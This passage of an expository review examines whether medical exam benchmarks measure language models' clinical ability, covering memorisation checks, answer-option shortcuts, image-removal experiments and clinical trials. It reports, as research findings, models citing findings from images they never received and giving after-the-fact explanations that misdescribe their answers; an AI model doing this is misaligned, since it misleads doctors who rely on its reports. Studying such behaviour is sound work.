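ReMedQA suggests that removing the options has a smaller effect. GPT-OSS-120B got 67.8% of its questions right in all forms except "none of the provided options", so it must have scored at least 67.8% without options, which is at most 19.3 points below its score in the original form. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured a fall of 27.1 points for the same model. The two studies used different selections of questions, but marking probably also contributed to the difference, since ReMedQA's judge matched written answers to the original options.

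The options clearly help, but recognition alone adds less than 31 points. Nobody in the study gave doctors the questions without options, but their scores would surely fall too.

### Rebuilding a question from its options

To look for memorised questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the four answer options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The judge then decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%.

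The figure of a quarter may overstate memorisation, because a model can match a question without remembering it. Anyone with some medical knowledge who saw the four thyroid options could guess that the question asks for the cause of a thyroid disorder. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check 120 of the accepted reconstructions in two independent passes. In both passes, it rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. It found no reconstruction in either pass that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. However, the prompt for the reconstructions included an instruction not to invent details about the patient, which made distinctive details less likely to appear.

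Memorised questions seem to add little to the scores, because accuracy hardly drops when the questions a model can rebuild are left out. Average multiple-choice accuracy was 82.3% on all questions and 81.0% on those the model couldn't rebuild, which made up between 73% and 91% of the total, depending on the model.

Models scored higher on the questions they could rebuild, at 88.4% with the answer options. The advantage was 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them. In odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), it was a factor of about 1.8 in both cases. The gap in points is larger without the options because a score of 48% has more room to rise than one of 81%, so the larger gap does not show that memory matters more without the options.

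Even that advantage may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from memory, because easy questions are simpler both to answer and to rebuild. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by comparing models on the same question. If memory helps, models that can rebuild a question should be more likely to answer it correctly than models that can't. They found no clear difference (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no association).

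A model's failure to reconstruct a case from four short answer options is weak evidence that the question was absent from its training data. The model might still produce a memorised answer when given the case.

### Looking for exact copies

A more direct test is to give a model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 180 questions and twelve models, using two prompts. One named the benchmark and asked for the exact wording, and the other described the text only as a medical exam question. If a model had memorised the benchmark's text, naming the source should help it. The completions' average similarity to the original text was nearly the same with both prompts, at 22.4 and 22.3 out of 100. Of the 2,160 completions for each prompt, 10 were near-exact when the benchmark was named and 4 when it wasn't.

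Older results on other benchmarks are less reassuring. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a study in which GPT-4 filled in the exact text of a hidden wrong option in MMLU questions 57% of the time. That is harder to explain by inference, because the question writer could have chosen many other wrong answers. Some options are predictable, though, such as the missing number in a sequence.

A developer can search its own training data instead of relying on these indirect tests. Singhal, Tu and colleagues did this for Med-PaLM 2 in 2023. They counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or at least 512 characters in a row, appeared in the text used to train the underlying model. They found overlap for 0.9% of MedQA's test questions and 48% of MMLU's medical genetics questions. The model was significantly more accurate on overlapping questions in just one set, MedMCQA, where the difference was 4.6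 points.

For MedQA, 0.9% is about 12 questions, so exact copies could have added less than one point to the score of 86.5%. The search would have missed paraphrases, translations and student forum discussions of a question, any of which could teach a model the answer. It also did not cover today's models, whose training data is newer and mostly secret.

Together, these tests suggest that word-for-word memory explains little of the high scores on medical exams. They are much less informative about looser familiarity. A model trained on thousands of questions from the same question banks can learn which facts examiners like to ask about, and how they ask, without memorising any single question.

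### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

Griot and colleagues invented an organ, the Glianorex, so that models could not answer questions about it from remembered facts. A physician wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote questions from their textbooks, for a total of 488 four-option questions. The tested models had never seen the textbooks, so a model that relied only on knowledge would have had to guess and should have scored about 25%.

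The models averaged 63.8% across the English questions and their French translations. Two physicians who had recently taken part of the US licensing exam answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27% each, about the same as guessing. They said that much of the test asked for facts about the organ that they had no way of knowing.

To see where the models' marks came from, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the answer options without the questions. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it had both. Guessing would score 25%, so with the options alone it earned 21.5 of the 45.1 points it had scored above chance, or 48%. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference.

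The model's written reasoning gives some idea of how it chose. It sometimes picked the most specific option, reasoning that exam writers put more detail into right answers. It also sometimes applied the general features of real autoimmune diseases to the invented one, or made up facts about the Glianorex. Option length doesn't seem to have been a clue, because the options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the others.

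Some of the points that depended on the question may reflect sensible inference from real diseases, since a doctor facing a rare condition also starts from similar ones. The physicians' low scores suggest that there wasn't much to infer, but two people are a small sample.

The main weakness of the test is that language models wrote both the right and the wrong answers. A model may be able to pick out the right answer from another model's habits of wording, which a physician wouldn't notice. Griot and colleagues used two different models as writers to guard against this, but both could have such habits. The 64% is therefore good evidence that a model can score highly without knowledge, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how many points clever guessing adds on MedQA, whose questions people wrote. Models with higher MedQA scores also tended to score higher on the Glianorex questions,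 but that may be because stronger models tend to be better at most things.

### When the right answer is missing

If an examiner replaces "Antibodies that stimulate the thyroid" with "None of the other answers", a model that has worked out the case will choose the new option because its own answer is missing. A model that relies on recognition may instead choose the viral infection, which can also raise thyroid hormone levels but doesn't make the eyes protrude.

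Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tried this with eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They tested the large models on 100 questions that those models had all answered correctly in the original form, so any wrong answer on the changed version was a new mistake. Every model made many new mistakes when "None of the above" was one of the options. When the prompt only mentioned that there might be no right answer, most models answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly. Models trained to reason before answering generally did better. The models in ReMedQA had the same weakness.

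This result is worrying for any system that picks from a list, such as a program that suggests a diagnosis code, but it less clearly shows a lack of medical reasoning. If a question asks which of the following is most likely, the most likely of the remaining options literally answers it. Exam writers also seldom make "none of the above" correct, so both students and models have reason to distrust it. A fair test needs some questions where "none of the above" is available but wrong, to show how often a model picks it without good reason.

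Wen and colleagues also looked for memorised answers by shuffling the options. The large models mostly kept their answers, but the small ones often changed theirs. The small models were more consistent when asked whether a given answer was true or false. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that these models have the knowledge but repeat a memorised letter in the familiar format. A simpler possible explanation is that a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question but only a quarter of the time on a four-option one, so an unsure model will look more consistent on true-or-false questions.

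### Image questions without the images

A larger set of changes comes from a Microsoft team. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on questions that pair a short case with a scan, photograph or other image. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in June 2026. In the 2025 preprint, removing the images had these effects on two of the models:

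| Questions | GPT-5 with images | GPT-5 without | GPT-4o with images | GPT-4o without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* (1,141) | 86.6% | 82.9% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (743) | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| The *New England Journal* questions that need the image (175) | 66.3% | 37.7% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

The *JAMA* result reflects the questions more than the models. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks found that most *JAMA* questions can be answered from the text, so a good doctor would also do well without the images.

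The last row covers 175 questions that clinicians had agreed nobody could answer from the text, which often just asks for the diagnosis. Guessing among five options would get about 35 right (20%), while GPT-5 got 66. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it refused to answer, which is what a doctor should do when the scan is missing. Ordinary accuracy counts refusals as wrong, so GPT-4o scores lower than guessing would.

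Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options taken from unrelated questions. GPT-5's scores on the 175 questions were:

| Wrong options replaced | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

With the image, the new options make the test easier, as they should when the wrong answers are obviously out of place. Without the image, GPT-5 falls to chance, so its earlier marks above chance must have come from the original set of options. One explanation is that examiners choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right one tends to be the option that has something in common with all the others. Another is that the model recognised the set of options from its training data and remembered the answer. The experiment can't separate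 these two explanations, but it does count against the idea that GPT-5 simply picks the more common diagnosis, because that habit should have kept working to some extent with the new options.

Some of the other tests are weaker than Gu and colleagues suggest in the preprint. Without the image, GPT-5 lost ten of its 66 correct answers when the options were reordered, which they treat as a sign of shortcuts. With the image, it gained eight, which they attribute partly to chance, but chance could explain both changes.

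In their preprint, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They describe this as models relying on learned links between images and answers, but GPT-5 still chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, far more often than it would have by guessing. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

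They also checked the models' reasoning by hand and found that models sometimes justified a right answer with findings from an image they had never received. An early misreading of an image often led to a confident wrong conclusion. Some of the published examples are explanations GPT-5 gave when asked after it had answered, which may not describe how it reached the answer but would still mislead a doctor.

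Newer models in the study did better than older ones even on the altered questions, so some of the rise in benchmark scores reflects real progress. Papers should report scores with and without images side by side, because the difference is the part of the score that depends on reading the image.

### Keeping a test unseen

Keeping test questions or their answers private, as MedMCQA does for its official test, helps against contamination only if researchers use the private part. Many, including Nananukul and Kejriwal, use the public validation questions instead. Outsiders also cannot check a private answer key for errors, whereas experts could read MMLU's key and found faulty virology answers. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers, so they stay private only if the developer agrees not to keep them.

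Newly written questions temporarily avoid the problem of memorisation. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend releasing them on a fixed schedule and reporting separate scores for questions that appeared after a model's training data ends. Griot and colleagues suggest writing them about medical findings from after that date, so that a model can't have memorised either the questions or the facts they test, although a wrong answer may then only reflect the absence of a trial from the training data.

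A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder, so a lower score alone doesn't prove contamination. To separate difficulty from memorisation, a reader needs a comparison, such as the scores of doctors who have seen neither test. Suppose a model scores 95% on an old test and 88% on a new one, while these doctors score 80% and 74%. The new test is about six points harder for the doctors, so only about one point of the model's seven-point fall needs another explanation.

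It is cheaper to generate tests by program. *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) produces questions about cancer scans from radiology reports, partly because existing public sets may have leaked into training data. A hospital could in principle generate a fresh set whenever it has new reports. The main risk is a faulty answer key, as in *ClinicalBench*.

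Benchmark makers can also alter existing questions. Wen and colleagues propose shuffling the options, adding wrong answers close to the right one, replacing terms with synonyms and including versions with no right answer. These changes are easy to automate and would stop a model from scoring well by recalling memorised letters or exact wording, but they would do little against a model that has learned the underlying fact from the original question. Wen and colleagues also suggest training models on altered questions to make them more consistent, but this would make the altered test familiar too.

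Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest screening new questions before release and rewriting any that several models can reconstruct from the options. Most successful reconstructions seem to come from inference, so screening would mainly catch questions whose options reveal too much. This is worth doing because such options help a model equally whether or not it has seen the question.

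## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts clinical performance

A hospital that chooses a model because of its MedQA score assumes that a model that answers more exam questions correctly will make fewer mistakes with patients. Researchers have tested this assumption using hospital records, published clinical evaluations, experiments with doctors and members of the public, and a few trials in clinics.

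### Construct validity and its parts

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for things like depression, which can't be measured directly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to medical benchmarks and explains its parts using the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s.

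Content validity means that the questions cover the whole subject in sensible proportions. A 1982 study found that the Beck questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression, only partly covered changes in sleep and eating, and left out agitation. Criterion validity means that the scores agree with an outside measure of the same thing, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. If the outside measure comes later, psychologists call this predictive validity. A 2015 study tested this by checking whether patients' answers to the questionnaire's item on suicide were associated with later attempts and deaths. Discriminant validity means that the scores don't follow unrelated abilities. A depression questionnaire that mainly picked out slow readers would lack it.

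For a medical benchmark, content validity requires questions about treatment and follow-up as well as diagnosis. Criterion validity requires that a model that correctly answers exam questions about blood clots in the lung can also recognise these clots in patients' records. Predictive validity requires that the models with the best scores this year make the fewest mistakes when clinics use them next year.

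### MedQA against hospital records

The argument of Alaa and colleagues has four premises:

1. Papers about medical models claim abilities, such as clinical knowledge or reasoning, that nobody can observe directly.
2. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from exam questions. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, 60% used public benchmarks made from medical exams.
3. Examiners have spent decades refining these exams by watching how people perform. There is no compelling reason to assume that a score has the same meaning for a language model.
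4. Hospitals hold records of real clinical decisions, so researchers can check whether it does.

They conclude that researchers should validate a benchmark before using it to support claims about models. The argument depends most on the third premise. A student who passes a licensing exam has usually also spent years around patients, so the exam can leave out much of what the student learned there. A model with the same score may have learned none of it. This leaves the link between score and skill unproven for models, but doesn't rule it out.

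To test it, Alaa and colleagues took MedQA questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each one, they searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten progress notes in which a doctor had listed that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matching cases. They also calculated α, the model's accuracy on cases whose matching question it had answered correctly. The last column below is not in their paper but follows from the other three, if every question has the same number of cases:

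| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Cases whose question it got right (α) | Cases whose question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

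Average accuracy falls from 61% on MedQA to 36% on the real cases, partly because the real cases came without answer options. Alaa and colleagues point out that α, the accuracy on cases whose MedQA question the model answered correctly, is only slightly higher than accuracy on all the real cases. They infer that a right answer on MedQA is weak evidence of how a model will handle real decisions. That comparison hides most of the effect, because the figure for all cases includes the cases used to calculate α. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of the cases whose question it had answered correctly and on about 9% of the others. For most of these models, then, MedQA results give some indication of which drugs and diagnoses they will handle well.

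MedQA scores were much worse at predicting how the models would rank on the real cases. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the real cases, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero (−0.04). GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to 0.12. With only seven models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. Matching a model's answer to the patient's plan is also a rough test, because a plan may list several drugs for several problems, and a model that names a different one isn't necessarily wrong.

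The same study compared the content of MedQA and the hospital's notes. MedQA has proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment, and its cases mention far fewer medical concepts.

### What a correlation of 0.59 allows

A larger study, *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025), collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 previously published studies and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA had the strongest relationship with clinical scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. The medical benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another.

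Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, a correlation that is easier to interpret because it is the share of pairs of models in the same order on both measures minus the share in the opposite order. For MedQA it is 0.52, so if there are no ties, 76% of pairs are in the same order and 24% are reversed. Picking the model with the higher MedQA score will therefore give the clinically better of the two about three times in four, which is useful for drawing up a shortlist but a poor basis for a final choice.

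A correlation also doesn't measure the level of performance. If every model's clinical score dropped by 40 points, the correlation would stay the same. So a correlation of 0.59 is not evidence that a model that scores 95% on MedQA will be right about 95% of patients, or even half of them.

The 0.59 may flatter the benchmark, because much of the "clinical" evidence resembles an exam. Clinical vignettes supplied 39% of the evaluations, quizzes 23% and board examinations 16%, and two-thirds of all the evaluations were multiple-choice. The correlation was higher where the task was closer to MedQA:

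| Clinical evaluation | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|
| Board examinations | 0.76 |
| Clinical vignettes | 0.54 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 |
| Overall management of patients | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from clinical text | 0.28 |

Some of these figures rest on little data. Only seven tasks involved answering patients, and tasks had fewer than four models to compare on average. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Nobody had published 42% of the medical benchmark scores, so Kim and Yoon had to estimate them from the models' other results.

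Their results also raise a problem of discriminant validity. GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems for schoolchildren, correlated at 0.54 with clinical scores, and HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.52. PubMedQA, which is made from medical research, correlated at only 0.39. MedQA may therefore predict clinical scores in large part because it measures general ability, which school mathematics problems measure nearly as well.

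The correlation also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Age predicts blood pressure fairly well among adults in general but hardly at all among people aged 60 to 61, because the small effect of one year disappears among all the other differences between them. If r is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread in a narrower group divided by the spread in the full one, the correlation in the narrower group is

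r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere. Suppose that MedQA scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in the full group, where the correlation is 0.59:

| Standard deviation of MedQA scores | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 15 points (all models) | 0.59 |
| 7.5 points | 0.34 |
| 3 points | 0.14 |
| 0.2 points | 0.01 |

The last row roughly describes the nine models that score between 96.0% and 96.6% on Vals AI's leaderboard. Their MedQA ranking is practically useless as a guide to clinical performance, even if the test separates Llama 3.1 8B from o1 reasonably well. For the same reason, a study that finds no correlation among a handful of leading models has not shown that the benchmark measures nothing.

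### Lower scores on practical tests

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests, 45% to 69% on the practical ones and 40% to 50% on safety assessments. They conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

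"Insufficient" is fair, but the gap between those ranges does not measure anything, because the ranges come from different models on tests with different marking rules. Gong and colleagues say that they are not pooled estimates. One of the practical scores is 60% on HealthBench, where physicians without AI scored 13%, which clearly does not reflect how competent they were. A harder test will also produce lower scores even if it ranks the models in the same order as MedQA does.

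A study cited in the review makes a fairer comparison because it changes only how the model receives the case. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when models read a written case to 62.7% when they had to obtain the facts in conversation. *MediQ* and *Hx2Dx* found the same kind of drop.

### Whose questions the tests contain

Even a benchmark made of real people's questions can have poor content validity. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, examined 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench and HealthSearchQA. GPT-5.2 labelled each query by topic, purpose, age group and other features. Two physicians checked 80 of the queries and found 97% of the labels reasonable. Rajkomar and colleagues, who work at Apple, then compared the queries with a survey of visits to doctors' offices in the United States:

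| Reason | Share of benchmark queries | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Of the queries, 6.4% were about children and 4.6% were about people over 65. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% and text copied from medical records in 0.6%, although patients increasingly paste such documents into chatbots. The benchmarks contained 73 queries involving suicidal thoughts, but only nine came from the newer benchmarks, such as HealthBench, that are meant to resemble chatbot use.

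Office visits are an imperfect standard, because people don't take the same problems to a chatbot as to a doctor. Someone with diabetes has to see a doctor for a prescription but may ask a chatbot only about a new rash. The age figures are probably too low, since a 70-year-old who doesn't mention their age counts as an ordinary adult.

The benchmarks include 1,037 queries about chronic disease, enough to estimate a model's accuracy on them to within about three percentage points if developers reported it separately. Rajkomar and colleagues therefore go too far, for chronic disease, when they write that benchmarks provide "no evaluation evidence" on the neglected categories. The nine conversations about suicide are far too few for a useful estimate. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether models do worse on the neglected topics. They do establish that an average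 over these queries is mostly an average over low-risk questions from unspecified adults.

### The same models, with and without people

The most direct test of how much a model's knowledge helps the public is a randomised experiment from Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illnesses and emergencies, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

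Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

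| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

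The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a control group success rate of up to about 48%. The control group did not differ significantly from any other group in choosing a course of action. If the control group is the baseline and the models alone are the oracle, the chatbot users' gap recovery on conditions is nearly −30%.

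The table shows two drops in accuracy. The models could identify a relevant condition about 95% of the time but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations, often because participants had left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 participants omitted important information from their first message, and only seven of those supplied more later. The second drop came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants chose barely better than that, with 39% of their final answers correct.

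The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 95% to under 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy is lost when people use the models. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions made success more likely. Participants named only 1.3 on average, and a model answering alone may have named several. Choosing a course of action gives a cleaner comparison because everyone had to pick exactly one. On that task, the models alone averaged 56.3%, about 12 points more than the best group of users.

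Bean and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted the users' poor results. They found 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results. In several cases the model scored above 80% on MedQA while its users scored below 20%, and the two scores were largely uncorrelated. The gap between the scores is convincing, but the lack of correlation is weaker evidence because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so a score of 80% on that topic has a margin of error of about 32 points.

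Simulated patients didn't predict the results either. When GPT-4o played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for real people. It was also far too uniform, as its ten attempts at the course of action were either all right or all wrong for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. This is a serious concern for the many benchmarks that replace the patient with a program, since real patients vary in what they mention and believe.

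The experiment used models from 2024 and healthy people who were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill. Newer models may ask better questions, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher benchmark scores will carry over to users, but they didn't in this experiment. When tested without users, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 at choosing a course of action, yet neither model's users did significantly better than the control group.

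### Doctors with a model, and a model against doctors

Medical training doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so a model could not have memorised them. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next tests to order.

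Doctors had a median score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. With the unaided doctors as the baseline and GPT-4 alone as the oracle, the doctors who had GPT-4 closed 2 points of the 18-point gap, or 11%.

One likely reason is that the physicians had to write their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt for the model working alone. Of the physicians, 58% had never used a chatbot or used one less than once a month. The 92% is also uncertain because it comes from three runs on six cases, and the interval for GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors runs from 2 to 30 points. Still, GPT-4 had a real advantage on unseen cases, which is evidence that it could do more than answer familiar exam questions.

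Stronger evidence of that kind appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, took 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and gave their records, as text, to OpenAI's o1, to GPT-4o and to two experienced physicians. Each produced a list of possible diagnoses at three stages of the patient's visit. Two other physicians rated the lists and could seldom tell which came from a machine. The shares of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one were:

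| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases and the better physician in 42. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two cases. The study used untidied records rather than cases prepared by an exam writer, which answers one of the main objections to MedQA. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that o1's success with such records was the big conclusion for him. o1 was at the top of Vals AI's MedQA list, and it also did well on these real records. It did better than GPT-4o, as their exam scores would suggest.

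Two physicians can't represent the whole profession, especially when they differed by up to nine points. They were also working from records and could not see the patient. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objects that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues similarly point out that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that a correct diagnosis is only part of those decisions.

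The paper's other experiments also mostly favour the model. On five cases about managing patients, o1-preview, an early version of o1, had a median score of 89%, compared with 41% for doctors using GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using their usual resources. But the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss, which is arguably the most important skill at triage.

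The Boston and Oxford results are compatible. In Boston, hospital staff had already questioned the patient and written down the answers, and nobody had to act on the model's list. In Oxford, people with no medical training had to gather the information and act on the model's response.

### Trials with patients

A direct test of whether benchmark scores predict clinical performance would randomly assign patients to two versions of the same tool, one using a high-scoring model and the other a low-scoring one. The trials so far compare a single tool with ordinary care, with another version of itself or with nothing, so they show whether that tool helped but not whether benchmark scores predict how much a tool helps.

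The largest of these trials took place in Kenya, at clinics run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the care there. Their records system includes AI Consult, a program that reads the notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. AI Consult used GPT-4o in the trial, according to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026).

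*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Arora and Singhal, 2025), an earlier study, covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated the quality of care. OpenAI, a partner in the study, reports that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The later trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

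The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The busiest clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, which the researchers estimate at about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A failure rate of 2% was also hard to improve on, because most patients would probably have recovered within two weeks anyway.

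Expert reviewers did find better work in the AI group, where clinicians had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. As in Oxford, much of the sound advice was not reflected in the final decision. The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool.

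Trials of chatbots for patients have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which users of a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison because some of the benefit may come from getting any attention at all. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a year's access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers.

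In October 2026 *The Lancet* published a study in which AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, took the histories of 98 patients at one hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE did better or worse than a nurse or a paper form would have.

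A small South Korean trial comes closest to separating the effect of the model from that of the tool around it. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, enrolled 45 dialysis patients and gave two-thirds of them a chatbot for four weeks, in one of two versions. Only the personalised version used the patient's own clinical measurements. Patients with that version had significantly lower unmet needs for information about medicines and diet afterwards than those with the general one (2.93 against 3.86 on a five-point scale). They did not do significantly better than patients with standard care, but with 14 people left in each group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Both chatbots searched the same knowledge base and ran on GPT-4o, so any benchmark of the underlying model would have given them the same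 score.

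## Clinical claims drawn from benchmark scores

A company that announces a high score usually wants readers to conclude that its product is safe or useful for patients. To reach that conclusion from "this system scores 95% on this test", a reader needs at least six more premises:

1. The score is right. The answer key is sound, the marking is fair, and the company didn't pick the best of many runs.
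2. The tested system is the one people will use, with the same model version, settings and search tools.
3. The test measures a skill that the clinical task requires.
4. The system does about as well with the patients it will meet and the information available about them.
5. The people who read its answers act on the good ones and reject the bad ones.
6. The resulting decisions are better than those people would have made without it, and its mistakes don't cancel out the benefit.

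If each of the six premises had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only 53% (0.9⁶). The 90% figure is invented, and it is probably too high for some products. A benchmark can provide good evidence about the score and the skill, but it usually provides little about how people will use the answers.

*Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski's essay on disputes over medical AI scores, cites an analysis of almost 1,500 visits to primary-care clinics in Kenya. The analysis found that 99% of an AI tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes and were more likely to adopt a harmful recommendation than a beneficial one.

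### A perfect score on the licensing exam

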